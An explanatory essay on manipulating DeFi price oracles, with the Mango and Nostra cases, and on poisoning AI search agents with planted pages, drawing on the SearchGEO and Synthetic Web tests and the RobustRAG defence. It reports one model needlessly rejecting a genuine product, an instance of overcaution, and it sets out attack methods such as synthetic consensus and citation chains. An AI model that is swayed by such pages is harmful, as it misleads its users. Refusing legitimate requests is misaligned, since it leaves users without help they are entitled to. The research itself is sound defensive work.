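Ethereum made this easier in September 2022 with the Merge, its move from proof of work to proof of stake. Under proof of work, miners' computers competed to solve a puzzle, and nobody could know who would win the next block. Mackinga and colleagues thought a miner could still arrange two in a row by withholding blocks, but it was a gamble. Under proof of stake, people called validators lock up ether as a deposit, and the network picks one of them at random to produce each block. It publishes the results in advance so that validators can prepare, and ChainSecurity calculated that the order can be known up to 12.8 minutes ahead.

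A validator can therefore wait until it gets two consecutive blocks. ChainSecurity estimated that a validator with 0.15% of all deposits, worth about $35 million in August 2022, would get two in a row every 62 days on average. It would earn the ordinary rewards while it waited. Manipulating a TWAP at that moment would have "virtually no cost", though it would still require a large amount of capital.

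Uniswap's own researchers accepted the argument but disputed how much it mattered. In *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake*, Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022) calculated what it would take to move a 30-minute geometric average by 20%. The window contains 150 blocks, so an attacker who falsifies the price in only one block has to multiply it by 1.2 to the power of 150, or about 750 billion. (With an arithmetic mean, the factor would be 31.) In Uniswap's main pool for ether and the dollar-tracking token USDC, the trade would have required about $710 billion. An attacker who controlled three blocks in a row and held the false price for two of them would have needed $978 million. The researchers estimated that a validator with 1% of deposits would get three blocks in a row about once every five months, and one with 10% would get them 181 times a month. But they argued that validators that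 large would not risk their reputation.

These figures are reassuring about the deepest pools but are little guide to pools like INV's. The sums are huge because some deposits remain available at extreme prices. The researchers found that adding about $1.24 million of such deposits would raise the amount needed for a two-block attack by some $360 billion. A small token may have no such deposits, and its project may lack the spare money to supply them. Reputation is also a weaker deterrent when the attacker could be one of many anonymous validators.

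The attack does not seem to have become common. Stichler (2025), in *Does multi-block MEV exist?*, examined about 4.3 million block slots between the Merge and May 2024. Most validators auction the right to assemble a block to specialist firms called builders. If builders were exploiting consecutive blocks, they should have won more long runs than chance would predict and paid much more for the later blocks in a run. Stichler found fewer runs than in a simulation based on builders' daily market shares. Average payments rose only from about 0.05 ETH for single blocks to 0.08 ETH per block in runs of nine. Longer runs were more common than in a simulation based on monthly market shares, but Stichler attributes this to shifts in market share within the month.

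The auction may explain the result. It takes place just before each block, so a builder who sets up an opportunity in one block can lose the next block to a competitor, who then takes the profit. Stichler's data cannot show private agreements between builders and validators, and they leave out the roughly 10% of blocks that validators produced without the auction. A rare, well-concealed theft could also go unnoticed among millions of ordinary blocks. Still, the data are hard to reconcile with routine manipulation.

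The protection depends on how Ethereum currently assigns and sells blocks, which could change. In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) studied the lottery that selects validators. A validator with the last few blocks before a new draw can skip some of them to change the draw's outcome. Validators have more reason to do this if long runs of blocks become valuable, for instance because they allow oracle manipulation. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg describe systematic extraction of value across multiple blocks as weak on Ethereum at present, but warn that redesigns of block production could make it matter.

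### Resistance against delay

A longer window makes manipulation more expensive, but it also makes the reported price slower to follow the market. Suppose the price of ETH drops instantly from $2,000 to $1,000 and stays there. A half-hour arithmetic average falls by about $33 a minute and takes the full half-hour to reach the new price. The borrower from the first section, with 10 ETH of collateral and a debt of $12,000, can be liquidated once the reported price falls below $1,800, which takes six minutes. By then the loan is already bad debt, because the collateral is worth only $10,000.

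The delay also lets new borrowers profit at the lender's expense. With a 150% collateral requirement, a person can borrow more against ETH than it is worth while the reported price is above $1,500, which it is for the first 15 minutes after the crash. During that time, anyone can buy 10 ETH for $10,000, deposit them, borrow more than $10,000 and never repay the loan. The lender loses money as it would in an oracle attack, although nobody has manipulated a price. With a 24-hour window, as in the sample code that Uniswap offers developers, this would be possible for 12 hours.

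Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister acknowledge the problem and reply that lenders should accept only collateral whose price is unlikely to jump so far. This works for ether most of the time, but it rules out many small tokens. A lender most needs a long window for these tokens because the prices in their pools are cheap to move, but their real prices also tend to be the most volatile. No window is safe for such a token, so a lender may do better to refuse it or lend only small amounts against it.

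### Medians, limits and other oracles

A median avoids some of the weaknesses of an average. To change the median price over a window, a manipulator has to falsify the price for more than half of that time, however extreme the false prices are. But a median takes more computation and can be slower to reflect a real price change. After the crash described above, a half-hour median would stay at $2,000 for 15 minutes and then drop straight to $1,000. Liquidations would start nine minutes later than with the average.

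An exact median requires a contract to store many past prices, and reading one takes about three times as much computation as reading a TWAP. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the median from a few stored numbers and combines estimates over windows of different lengths to shorten the delay. In a test on 4.13 million prices from exchange pools between January 2022 and September 2023, its average error was 15.3% lower than a TWAP's and its delay was 49.3% shorter. On the team's measure of resistance to manipulation, it scored 75.4% higher than a TWAP but only about two-thirds as high as a centralised oracle. The reduction in delay is large enough to matter to a lender, but the test replayed old prices, so it could not show how attackers might adapt to the new rule.

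Another option is to limit how far each reading can move. Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister suggested capping the change between updates at about 2.5-fold. A manipulator would then need to control at least 30 blocks to move the half-hour average by 20%. They estimated that a validator would need 40% of all deposits to expect to control that many blocks in half an hour. Genuine price changes beyond the limit would take several blocks to register.

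*TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would stop price updates when too many recent readings disagree. The proposal explicitly favours safety over availability. It also notes that a manipulator can trigger the halt on purpose by falsifying enough readings, and a lender without a current price cannot liquidate loans as the market falls.

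Some lenders instead stopped using pool-based averages. According to the same proposal, Euler, a lending platform, moved several of its markets from TWAPs to Chainlink, whose operators gather prices from outside the pool and combine them with medians. After the April attack, Inverse said it was working with Chainlink on a price feed for INV, which had not had one before. Park and colleagues explain that minor coins do not attract Chainlink's operators, so the projects that most needed an alternative to a thin pool often had none.

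TWAPs remained in use in 2025 and 2026, but they are no longer the only method. Bai and colleagues estimate that they account for around 60% of token pricing on decentralised exchanges. Müller and colleagues (2026), who cover oracles in general, say that most oracles in service combine data from outside the blockchain and that fewer are purely on-chain. The two claims are compatible because the first covers only decentralised exchanges, while a large lender typically needs prices for major tokens, which trade heavily elsewhere.

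Uniswap's fourth version has no built-in price oracle, according to the security firm Electisec, and relies on optional add-ons instead. OpenZeppelin has published an add-on that combines a geometric average with a cap on how far each reading can move. Developers who want a TWAP from the new pools now have to choose and configure it themselves, including the length of the window, which Inverse's oracle failed to enforce.

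## Mango Markets, Nostra and prices combined from several sources

A lender can combine prices from several markets, which is called aggregation, instead of averaging one market's price over time. Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, averaged prices from three exchanges. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg bought the same token on all three and withdrew about $114 million, nearly everything the platform had available to lend.

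### The Mango Markets attack

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, sued Eisenberg three months later. Its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) describes the trades in detail. The CFTC's claims are allegations, but Eisenberg has said publicly that he took part and maintains that the trades were legal.

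Mango's customers could trade perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date whose value changes with a token's price. They could also borrow against their accounts, including gains they had not yet cashed in. One contract followed the price of MNGO, Mango's own token, which few people traded.

Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts on Mango and deposited $5 million in each. One account bought more than 400 million contracts at about $0.04 each, a $19 million position that would gain if MNGO rose. The other account took the opposite side of the trade and could lose no more than its deposit. On 11 October he bought large amounts of MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle. In less than half an hour the price rose from about $0.04 to $0.13 on one exchange, $0.45 on another and $0.91 on the third. The oracle averaged the three prices, and Mango's price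 for MNGO reached $0.54.

The winning position was now worth more than $200 million on paper. Eisenberg used it as collateral to withdraw the $114 million in bitcoin, ether and other tokens, then stopped buying MNGO. The token fell to about $0.02, half its original price, and the collateral lost nearly all its value.

Moving the price cost little compared with the proceeds. On the exchange where MNGO reached $0.45, Eisenberg paid a little over $75,000 for about a million tokens. Traders there normally traded about 120,000 tokens an hour, so his position on Mango equalled four or five months of trading on that exchange.

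Eisenberg could not have relied on a flash loan, which lasts for only one transaction, because the purchases took about twenty minutes on separate exchanges. He needed capital that he could leave in place, so he funded the two Mango accounts with $10 million before he began. The CFTC says he joined one of the exchanges with a false name and false identification. A half-hour average would have lowered the oracle's reading but might not have stopped the theft, because the buying lasted most of that time. Eisenberg was more worried about other sellers. In a chat message six days before the attack, which the complaint quotes from a journalist's screenshots, he said he did not know how much "hidden liquidity" would appear as the price rose.

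The day after the attack, the attacker proposed a settlement to Mango's token holders, who vote on how the platform is run. He would return about $51 million and keep about $65 million as a "bug bounty", a reward for reporting a flaw. Mango's published rules limited bounties to $1 million and excluded flaws that the finder had already exploited. On 13 October the token holders approved a revised deal in which he returned about $67 million and kept $47 million, and Mango promised not to pursue a criminal investigation. Mango added $25 million from its treasury to compensate its users. The SEC (2023), which regulates securities, puts the amount taken at $116 million, slightly more than the roughly $114 million covered by the deal.

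### Faulty oracles and manipulated markets

The CFTC calls this "oracle manipulation", but Mango's oracle worked as its designers intended. It averaged prices from actual trades. Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* illustrates the difference with an asset that would trade at $100 under ordinary supply and demand. If a trader pushes the whole market to $200 and the oracle reports $200, the fault is in the market. The oracle is at fault if it reports $70 while the market stays at $100.

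Chainlink sells price feeds, so it benefits from this definition, under which an oracle that accurately reports a manipulated price is not at fault. The distinction between a wrong report and a manipulated price is still useful because the remedies differ. A better oracle would correct the $70 reading but would still report the manipulated $200.

An oracle can fail in this way without anyone manipulating the market. On 4 September 2026, the oracle provider Pragma briefly supplied wrong prices to Vesu, a lender on the Starknet network. This caused Vesu's contracts to liquidate 47 loans, affecting about $3 million of collateral, according to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026).

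Many cases lie between a faulty oracle and a manipulated market. Chainlink also treats poor market coverage as a fault in the oracle, for example when 85% of trading happens on two exchanges but the oracle reads only three smaller ones. The second bZx attack and the April 2022 attack on Inverse Finance fit this description, because bZx's oracle left out Synthetix and Inverse's left out Coinbase. Mango is closer to a manipulated market, because Eisenberg raised the price on every exchange the oracle read. But prices of $0.13 and $0.91 at the same moment hardly amount to a market price. Arbitrageurs had not had time to bring them together, and a program could have treated the gap as a reason to stop lending.

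Attackers were still using the same method four years later. In September 2026, according to Rekt, someone raised the price of the TONIC token about 300-fold and used the token as collateral to borrow $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lender on the Cronos blockchain. Cronos recovered $111.2 million by undoing 10,961 blocks of transactions, a rare exception to the rule that blockchain payments are final. The other $9.19 million had already left the chain.

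### The case against Eisenberg

Federal prosecutors charged Eisenberg with commodities fraud and manipulation in a complaint unsealed on 27 December 2022. The CFTC sued on 9 January 2023 and described the case as its first over a scheme of this kind (CFTC, 2023). The SEC sued on 20 January. In April 2024 a jury convicted him of both commodities charges and of wire fraud, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025).

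On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions, vacating the two commodities convictions and acquitting him of wire fraud. The Justice Department then had to decide whether to prosecute the two vacated charges again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal and filed their argument on 22 December 2025. The appeal was undecided when DL News published *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Eisenberg was then serving a four-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators had discovered when he was arrested over the Mango trades.

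Eisenberg's lawyers argued at trial that he had used a "successful, legal trading strategy" that the platform allowed, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. Supporters of this view often say that "code is law", meaning that whatever a program permits is legitimate.

The judge's reasoning was narrower. He found no evidence that Eisenberg had told Mango anything false. Mango had no terms of service and did not require borrowers to promise repayment. In his view, the word "borrow" on the site created no obligation, and the designers could as easily have chosen a different label. Prosecutors had argued that Eisenberg implied his collateral was valuable by borrowing against it, but the judge replied that the platform had measured its value itself.

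Prosecutors responded that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They pointed to Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum health level until they had repaid. They added that fraud does not require a written contract, and that Mango's program was no different in principle from the software a bank uses to approve loans. People controlled the program and could pause it, as they did after the attack. The CFTC also alleged in its complaint that Eisenberg deceived Mango by concealing that he had inflated the collateral and did not intend to repay.

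If the judge is right, a lender could strengthen its legal position by publishing terms that require repayment and forbid manipulation. The "code is law" argument is weaker for the trades on the other three exchanges, because people who bought MNGO there at an inflated price had not agreed to Mango's rules. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court did not treat Mango's design as relevant to whether those trades were lawful. The ruling therefore does not establish that anything a contract permits is legal. The attacker in this case announced his involvement on Twitter four days later, but most attackers do not identify themselves, so a conviction would do little to protect other lenders.

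### The Nostra attack of September 2026

On 17 September 2026 Nostra, another lender on Starknet, disclosed that one account had borrowed about $3.5 million against overvalued collateral, Nostra's own token NSTR. All the NSTR in circulation was worth only about $550,000, so Nostra's contracts had lent more than six times that value. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) pieces together what happened from the findings of several security firms and an independent researcher called Sprunky.

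Pragma, which had supplied wrong prices to Vesu two weeks earlier, also supplied Nostra's prices. The attacker created a small new pool for trading NSTR. GeckoTerminal, a service that collects prices from such pools, appears to have begun using it as a reference. A small purchase then raised the price in the pool from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. Pragma already had an accurate quote from another source, AVNU. The false quote arrived less than eleven minutes later, and Pragma's feed combined the two. Sprunky calculated that Nostra valued the collateral at about 8,306 times its true price. The attacker did not use a flash loan.

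These figures are consistent with a plain average of two quotes. If NSTR was worth 0.6 cents, the midpoint between that and $99 is about $49.50, roughly 8,250 times the true price. Averaging in the accurate quote halved the error, which made no practical difference.

Asymmetric Research, a security firm, says that Pragma offers medians, time-weighted prices and volume-weighted prices, and lets each lender choose. A median would not necessarily have helped Nostra, because programmers often compute the median of two quotes as their midpoint, which is the same as the mean. Müller and colleagues also consider a rule that returns the lower of two equally weighted quotes. This rule would have stopped the attack, but it would also let one false low quote trigger liquidations. When two quotes are far apart, a lender can tell that something is wrong but not which quote is right, so it is safer to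 refuse new loans.

Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Even if it did, the warning would not entirely excuse Pragma, because its feed combined a price of less than a cent with one of $99. Nostra also had earlier evidence of the risk. In March 2025 it paused borrowing against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and it acknowledged then that it had no alternative source of prices. Nostra promised a post-mortem of the September attack but had not published one by 23 September, when its lending market was still paused.

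### One false price out of three

With a third source, the median can differ from the mean. Suppose a token trades at $10 on three exchanges, and an attacker pushes the price on one of them to $100. The mean rises to $40, but the median, or middle price, is still $10.

Suppose the attacker deposits 3,000 of these tokens, really worth $30,000, with a lender that requires 150% collateral. If the lender values the tokens at the mean price, the deposit counts as $120,000 and supports a loan of $80,000. At the median price it supports a loan of $20,000, so the attacker would gain nothing by defaulting. Pushing the one false price to $1,000 would raise the mean to $340 and leave the median unchanged.

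In practice, honest prices differ slightly. If the two honest exchanges report $9.80 and $10.20, one false price can move the median only within that range. The median no longer limits the error this way if the attacker controls two of the three prices. With prices of $10, $100 and $100, the median is $100 and the mean is $70, so the median is further from the honest price.

All three of Mango's prices were false. The three peaks in the CFTC's complaint have a mean of about $0.50 and a median of $0.45. Even if Mango had used the lowest price, $0.13, a position of 400 million contracts would have shown a profit of about $36 million on a deposit of $5 million. Mango would have lost less, but the attack would probably still have been profitable.

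### Why deep pools should count for more

Giving each source an equal vote makes sense if all are equally hard to corrupt, but liquidity pools are not, because moving the price in a deeper pool costs more. Müller and colleagues worked out the cheapest attack on an oracle that combines several constant-product pools, and the weights that make this attack as expensive as possible.

For a weighted mean, an attacker can spread the trades over the pools in whatever way costs least. To raise the mean by a small fraction ε (0.1 for a 10% rise), the attacker must lose approximately

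cost ≈ (ε²/4) / Σ(wᵢ²/yᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of pool i, yᵢ is its quote reserve, and Σ is the sum over all pools. The cost is highest when each pool's weight equals its share of the total reserves. Müller and colleagues call these weights liquidity weights.

To manipulate a weighted median, the attacker only needs to move prices in pools that together make up half the total weight, and will choose the cheapest such set. Weighting pools by liquidity is again the best choice, and for the median this is true for a distortion of any size.

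Take a token with one pool of $8 million and two of $1 million, counting only the quote reserves. If arbitrageurs cannot respond until the oracle has read the prices, the attacker's smallest possible loss is about:

| Rule | To raise the price by 10% | To double it | To raise it tenfold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean, equal weights | $9,300 | $420,000 | $3.5 million |
| Median, equal weights | $4,500 | $243,000 | $3.0 million |
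| Mean, liquidity weights | $22,700 | $1.2 million | $7.6 million |
| Median, liquidity weights | $18,200 | $971,000 | $11.8 million |

With equal weights, the two small pools form a majority, so an attacker can double the median without touching the pool that holds 80% of the money. Weighting by liquidity gives the large pool the majority and quadruples the cost of the attack. An oracle designer who adds several tiny pools with equal weights to gain independent sources may therefore make the median cheaper to manipulate.

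A liquidity-weighted mean costs more than a liquidity-weighted median to shift by a small amount, because every pool contributes to it, but less to shift by a large amount. In a single pool, each further price increase costs more than the last until the price has tripled, and less after that. The cheapest way to raise the mean tenfold is therefore to push one small pool to about 90 times its original price and barely move the others. Müller and colleagues show that no single set of weights gives the mean the best protection at every size of distortion. A lender's collateral requirement can absorb a 10% error but not a tenfold one, so the liquidity-weighted median is usually the better choice.

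Liquidity weights depend on a reliable measure of liquidity. In the Nostra attack, the security firm BlockSec thought that the new pool's reported liquidity had influenced GeckoTerminal's decision to use it. The cost formulas also assume that other people own the reserves. Attackers who trade against their own pool recover the trading loss as its owners, unless an arbitrageur takes the money first. A weight based on such a pool's reserves would overstate how much protection the pool gives.

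If arbitrageurs can trade between pools instantly and without fees, the aggregation rule makes no difference. They bring every pool to the same price, so the mean and the median are equal, and the attacker has to pay to move the price across the combined reserves. In this example, doubling the price would cost about $1.2 million under any of the four rules. Müller and colleagues conclude that an oracle's resistance to manipulation depends mainly on how much money backs its prices, and less on how it combines them.

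### Limiting loans by market depth

No rule for combining prices helps when most of them are false. This can happen because an attacker has bought the token everywhere, as Eisenberg did, or because several feeds copy the same source. Adding more exchanges helps only if the token trades heavily on them, and a small token may have no deep market anywhere. AI agents that search the web face a similar problem with synthetic consensus.

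A lender can still limit how much depends on the price by setting an exposure cap, which is the most it will lend in total against one token, whatever the oracle reports. Chainlink recommends analysing market risk in detail before accepting thinly traded collateral. Müller and colleagues' condition for a safe oracle is that manipulating it should cost much more than an attacker could gain, and this leads to a way of setting the cap.

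Consider a token whose only pool has a quote reserve of $1 million, and a lender that requires 150% collateral. Let L be the cap, and suppose that an attacker multiplies the reported price by r and borrows the full L. The deposit must appear to be worth 1.5L, so its true value is 1.5L/r. The attacker makes a profit if

L(1 − 1.5/r) > cost of manipulation

Doubling the price costs about $121,000, and the attacker gains a quarter of L by defaulting, so the attack breaks even when L is about $485,000. A tenfold rise costs about $1.48 million and gains 85% of L, so it breaks even when L is about $1.74 million. Doubling is close to the attacker's best option, and a cap on L below $485,000 makes any distortion unprofitable. A prudent lender would set the cap much lower, because reserves can leave the pool afterwards. The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot reverse the trade before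 arbitrageurs respond.

A lending cap limits the loss even when it fails to deter an attack, whether the false price comes from a thin pool, a faulty average or a forged report. If Nostra had lent no more than a tenth of the value of all circulating NSTR, it could have lost at most about $55,000 instead of $3.5 million. At Mango, the only effective limit was the amount of money on the platform.

The cap has to apply to the token across all borrowers, since a limit for each borrower is useless if one person can open many anonymous accounts. It should also count paper profits on futures, which Eisenberg used as collateral. Even if each lender sets its own cap, the same attack may hit them all, because an attacker who pays once to move a price can then borrow from every lender that relies on it. Eisenberg reportedly told a journalist that he had been "exploring a number of lending platforms"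 that accepted small tokens.

Caps reduce how much honest holders of a small token can borrow and how much interest the lender earns. They are most restrictive for a project that wants to make its own token useful as collateral, as Inverse and Nostra did. But a lender that accepts more of a token than the market could absorb has a problem even without an attacker, because if borrowers default, liquidators have to sell the collateral, which will drive the price down. Nostra's oracle priced each NSTR token at many dollars, but even at the true price nobody could have sold $3.5 million of a token whose entire circulating supply was worth $550,000.

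## AI search agents facing one false page or several that agree

An AI agent that searches the web has to combine several sources into one answer, as Mango's oracle combined three prices. The agent has no fixed formula for this, so researchers have to test the agent to learn how much a false page changes its answer.

### A planted page

In 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested public chatbots by publishing an article on his own little-visited website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited the results of a made-up contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries were repeating the ranking as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

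Hardly anyone else could have written about this subject, so the chatbots had little to compare Germain's page with. The subject was like a token that trades in a single small pool. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried and failed to take the title with a page about a later contest. Germain guesses that his claim had more support by then, because several blog posts and his own BBC article had repeated it. If he is right, the BBC article strengthened the claim, even though it mentioned the claim only to say that it was false.

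Companies use the same method for profit. Germain cites a study of searches for the best product of some kind, in which ChatGPT drew about 44% of the time on a blog post where a company ranked itself first. He also found chatbots relying on a company's fake study of a medical product. In a similar test, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania, and several popular chatbots treated it as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

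### One false article among thousands

When only one page exists on a subject, a chatbot that repeats it isn't ignoring better evidence. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested what happens when true sources are plentiful. They used GPT-5 to generate four miniature webs, totalling 77 sites and 15,476 articles about invented laws, companies and court cases. They discarded any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four tries, leaving 587.

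For each question, an agent could search and read pages for up to 100 rounds before giving a short answer and stating its confidence. In the attack condition, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results, while all the true articles remained available.

One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a made-up study and attributed the $2.5 million figure to an earlier draft of the law. A false page can thus include a reason to ignore the true ones, which a false price cannot. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

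One false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. These are relative drops of between 65% and 86%. o4-mini and o1-mini got almost nothing right with or without the article, so their results don't measure the attack's effect.

The agents barely searched more when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and page reads per question with the false article and 6.45 without it. More searching would not necessarily have helped, since in one run GPT-5 made 162 searches and page reads and still put a series of events in the wrong order. The models' stated confidence also stayed high as their accuracy fell sharply, so a user could not have relied on it to spot wrong answers.

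Human annotators using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. This shows that the questions were answerable, and Shah and Ozgur claim no more than that. The test used 50 questions from one of the four webs. The annotators answered each question both with and without the false article, so some may have remembered an answer from the first attempt. They had also been told that some articles might be "plausible but false", a slightly stronger warning than the agents' instruction to be sceptical and compare sources.

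All six models came from OpenAI, which has since replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The researchers also used a plain prompt, without the extra checking steps that a commercial product might include.

### Forged authority, synthetic consensus and citation chains

A later paper, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), covered more developers and more kinds of attack. Its test, SearchGEO, used 44 requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models received every request once with ordinary Google results and six times with planted results, for a total of 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the attacker's chosen product or service.

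Three of the attacks relied on planted evidence that looked trustworthy:

- A forged authority is one page that imitates an institution, with invented credentials. It replaced the first of ten search results.
- In synthetic consensus, three pages that look like different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, recommend the same product without mentioning one another. They replaced the first three results.
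- A citation chain also used three pages. One posed as an authority, a review cited it, and a forum post cited both.

The table gives success rates for seven of the models and the average for all 13. The last column also includes three attacks that planted the claim in hidden parts of a page or in its search summary. Their average success rates ranged from 0.3% to 2.4%.

| Model | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain | All six attacks |
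|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Average of 13 models | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

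Results varied more by model than by type of attack. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released newer generations of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models tested, so the ranking may have changed.

The two attacks with higher success rates also planted three pages instead of one, so the averages do not show that agreement is persuasive. Chen and colleagues separated the effect of agreement from that of page count in a further test on Gemini 3 Flash. Planting the same forged authority page two or three times worked about as well as planting it once. With synthetic consensus, success rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repetition apparently did not sway the model, but it did not detect that differently written pages had one author.

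If three pages each had an independent 39% chance of persuading the agent, the chance that at least one succeeded would also be 77%. The extra pages may therefore have worked partly as extra attempts to persuade, and not only by agreeing with one another.

Moving the three planted pages to the middle or bottom of the results made no significant difference. The Synthetic Web experiment tested only the first position, and its paper suggested that agents may trust whatever comes first. At least for Gemini 3 Flash facing several planted pages, content mattered more than rank.

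The results for citation chains are more surprising, because the pages in a chain openly depend on one another and a careful reader would count them as one source. Yet the chain was more effective than synthetic consensus on nine of the 13 models and less effective on only two, both from Google. Most of the models seem to have treated the citations as extra support.

Pages can share an origin without anyone intending to deceive. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) distinguishes several identities controlled by one party from genuine publishers who copy one source. It does not count copying alone as a Sybil attack, the usual name for one party posing as many. An agent that counts pages would overcount its sources in both cases, but checking who owns the pages would catch only the identities controlled by one party.

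Faking agreement is also cheaper on the web than in a market. An attacker who wants to move a second deep pool has to risk more money, while a second web page costs little to write. Getting that page into the top results is harder, and SearchGEO assumes the attacker has already done so. Its percentages therefore give the chance of success once the pages are in place and do not measure how often real attackers get that far.

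The success rates leave out partial influence. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among citation-chain attacks that failed, 15.0% still moved the answer by at least 0.3. Asking the model to check its own work would not have helped much. On consumer technology questions, models gave their own manipulated answers an average credibility score of 0.61, while an outside model that did not know about the attack gave them 0.30.

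### Rejecting real products

The two models that best resisted the attacks did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.36 searches per case and seems to have relied on what it learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.90 searches per case, but attacks on it succeeded 9.1% of the time.

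Relying on training works only when the model already knows a good answer. Chen and colleagues tried ten requests about skills, which are add-ons, for the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw. The requests involved high-stakes tasks such as booking travel autonomously. With ordinary search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time. When three planted pages recommended a skill that did not exist, it accepted the skill in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it.

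Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted the invented skill, but it also rejected OpenClaw, which is real, or the use of an OpenClaw skill in eight of the ten cases with ordinary results and no attack. It gave no useful answer in any of them. The attack success rate does not measure this failure. An agent that rejected every unfamiliar product would score perfectly but be useless for finding new ones. An attacker might even benefit if fake brands made an agent suspicious of their genuine competitors.

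Claude's rejections seem to have depended on the stakes of the task. When the researchers changed four of the requests so that the skill only read information, Claude no longer rejected OpenClaw in any of them, though it still gave no useful answer in 75% of cases. It also did not reject Hermes Agent, another assistant, or ordinary developer tools in 11 clean tests. These samples are too small to show how common the problem is, but they do show that a model can achieve a high robustness score in a way that makes it less useful to the user.

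A prompt telling the agent to scrutinise sources and cross-check claims reduced the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. Running the models inside OpenClaw's standard software made forged authorities less effective against DeepSeek and MiniMax, but raised their success rate on Gemini by 31.8 percentage points.

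### Reading each passage separately

Instead of relying on the model's judgement, a developer can limit how much any one document affects the answer. The early work on this concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a method called RobustRAG, which isolates the passages before combining what they say:

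1. The system retrieves a set number of passages, such as ten.
2. It divides them into groups that do not overlap, often with one passage in each.
3. The model answers the question once for each group, seeing only that group, and may reply that it does not know.
4. The system combines the separate answers by a fixed rule.

In the penalty example, the false article's story about an earlier draft would no longer affect how the model read the true articles. The false article could still produce at most one wrong answer, as could a passage that contains a prompt injection.

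For multiple-choice questions, the fixed rule is a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to combine because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer from those keywords alone. Another version combines the model's next-word predictions from each group of passages. Each group can contribute a probability of at most 1 for any word, which limits the influence of a malicious passage.

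### A vote among ten passages

Xiang and colleagues proved that the attacker cannot change the result of a majority vote if the winning answer's lead among the remaining honest passages is larger than the number of false passages.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and counts each one as a vote for the answer it supports. An attacker gets three false pages into the results, which pushes out the three lowest-ranked honest passages. Of the seven honest passages left, five support the right answer, one supports an outdated answer and one has nothing relevant, so the right answer leads by four votes. Even if all three false pages support the outdated answer, the right answer still wins by five votes to four.

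If the attacker places a fourth page, it pushes out one more passage supporting the right answer. The honest passages then support the right answer by four to one, but adding the four false pages gives the wrong answer a five-to-four majority. Four of the ten passages are enough for the attacker because one honest passage was already mistaken. With prices, by contrast, four false readings out of ten could not push the median beyond the range of the honest ones.

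The guarantee also depends on honest sources agreeing. If seven honest reviews recommended five different products, with no product getting more than two votes, three planted reviews naming the same product would win. Recommendations, which SearchGEO tested, are therefore harder to protect by voting than questions with one correct answer. Voting gives no protection on a subject that only the attacker has written about.

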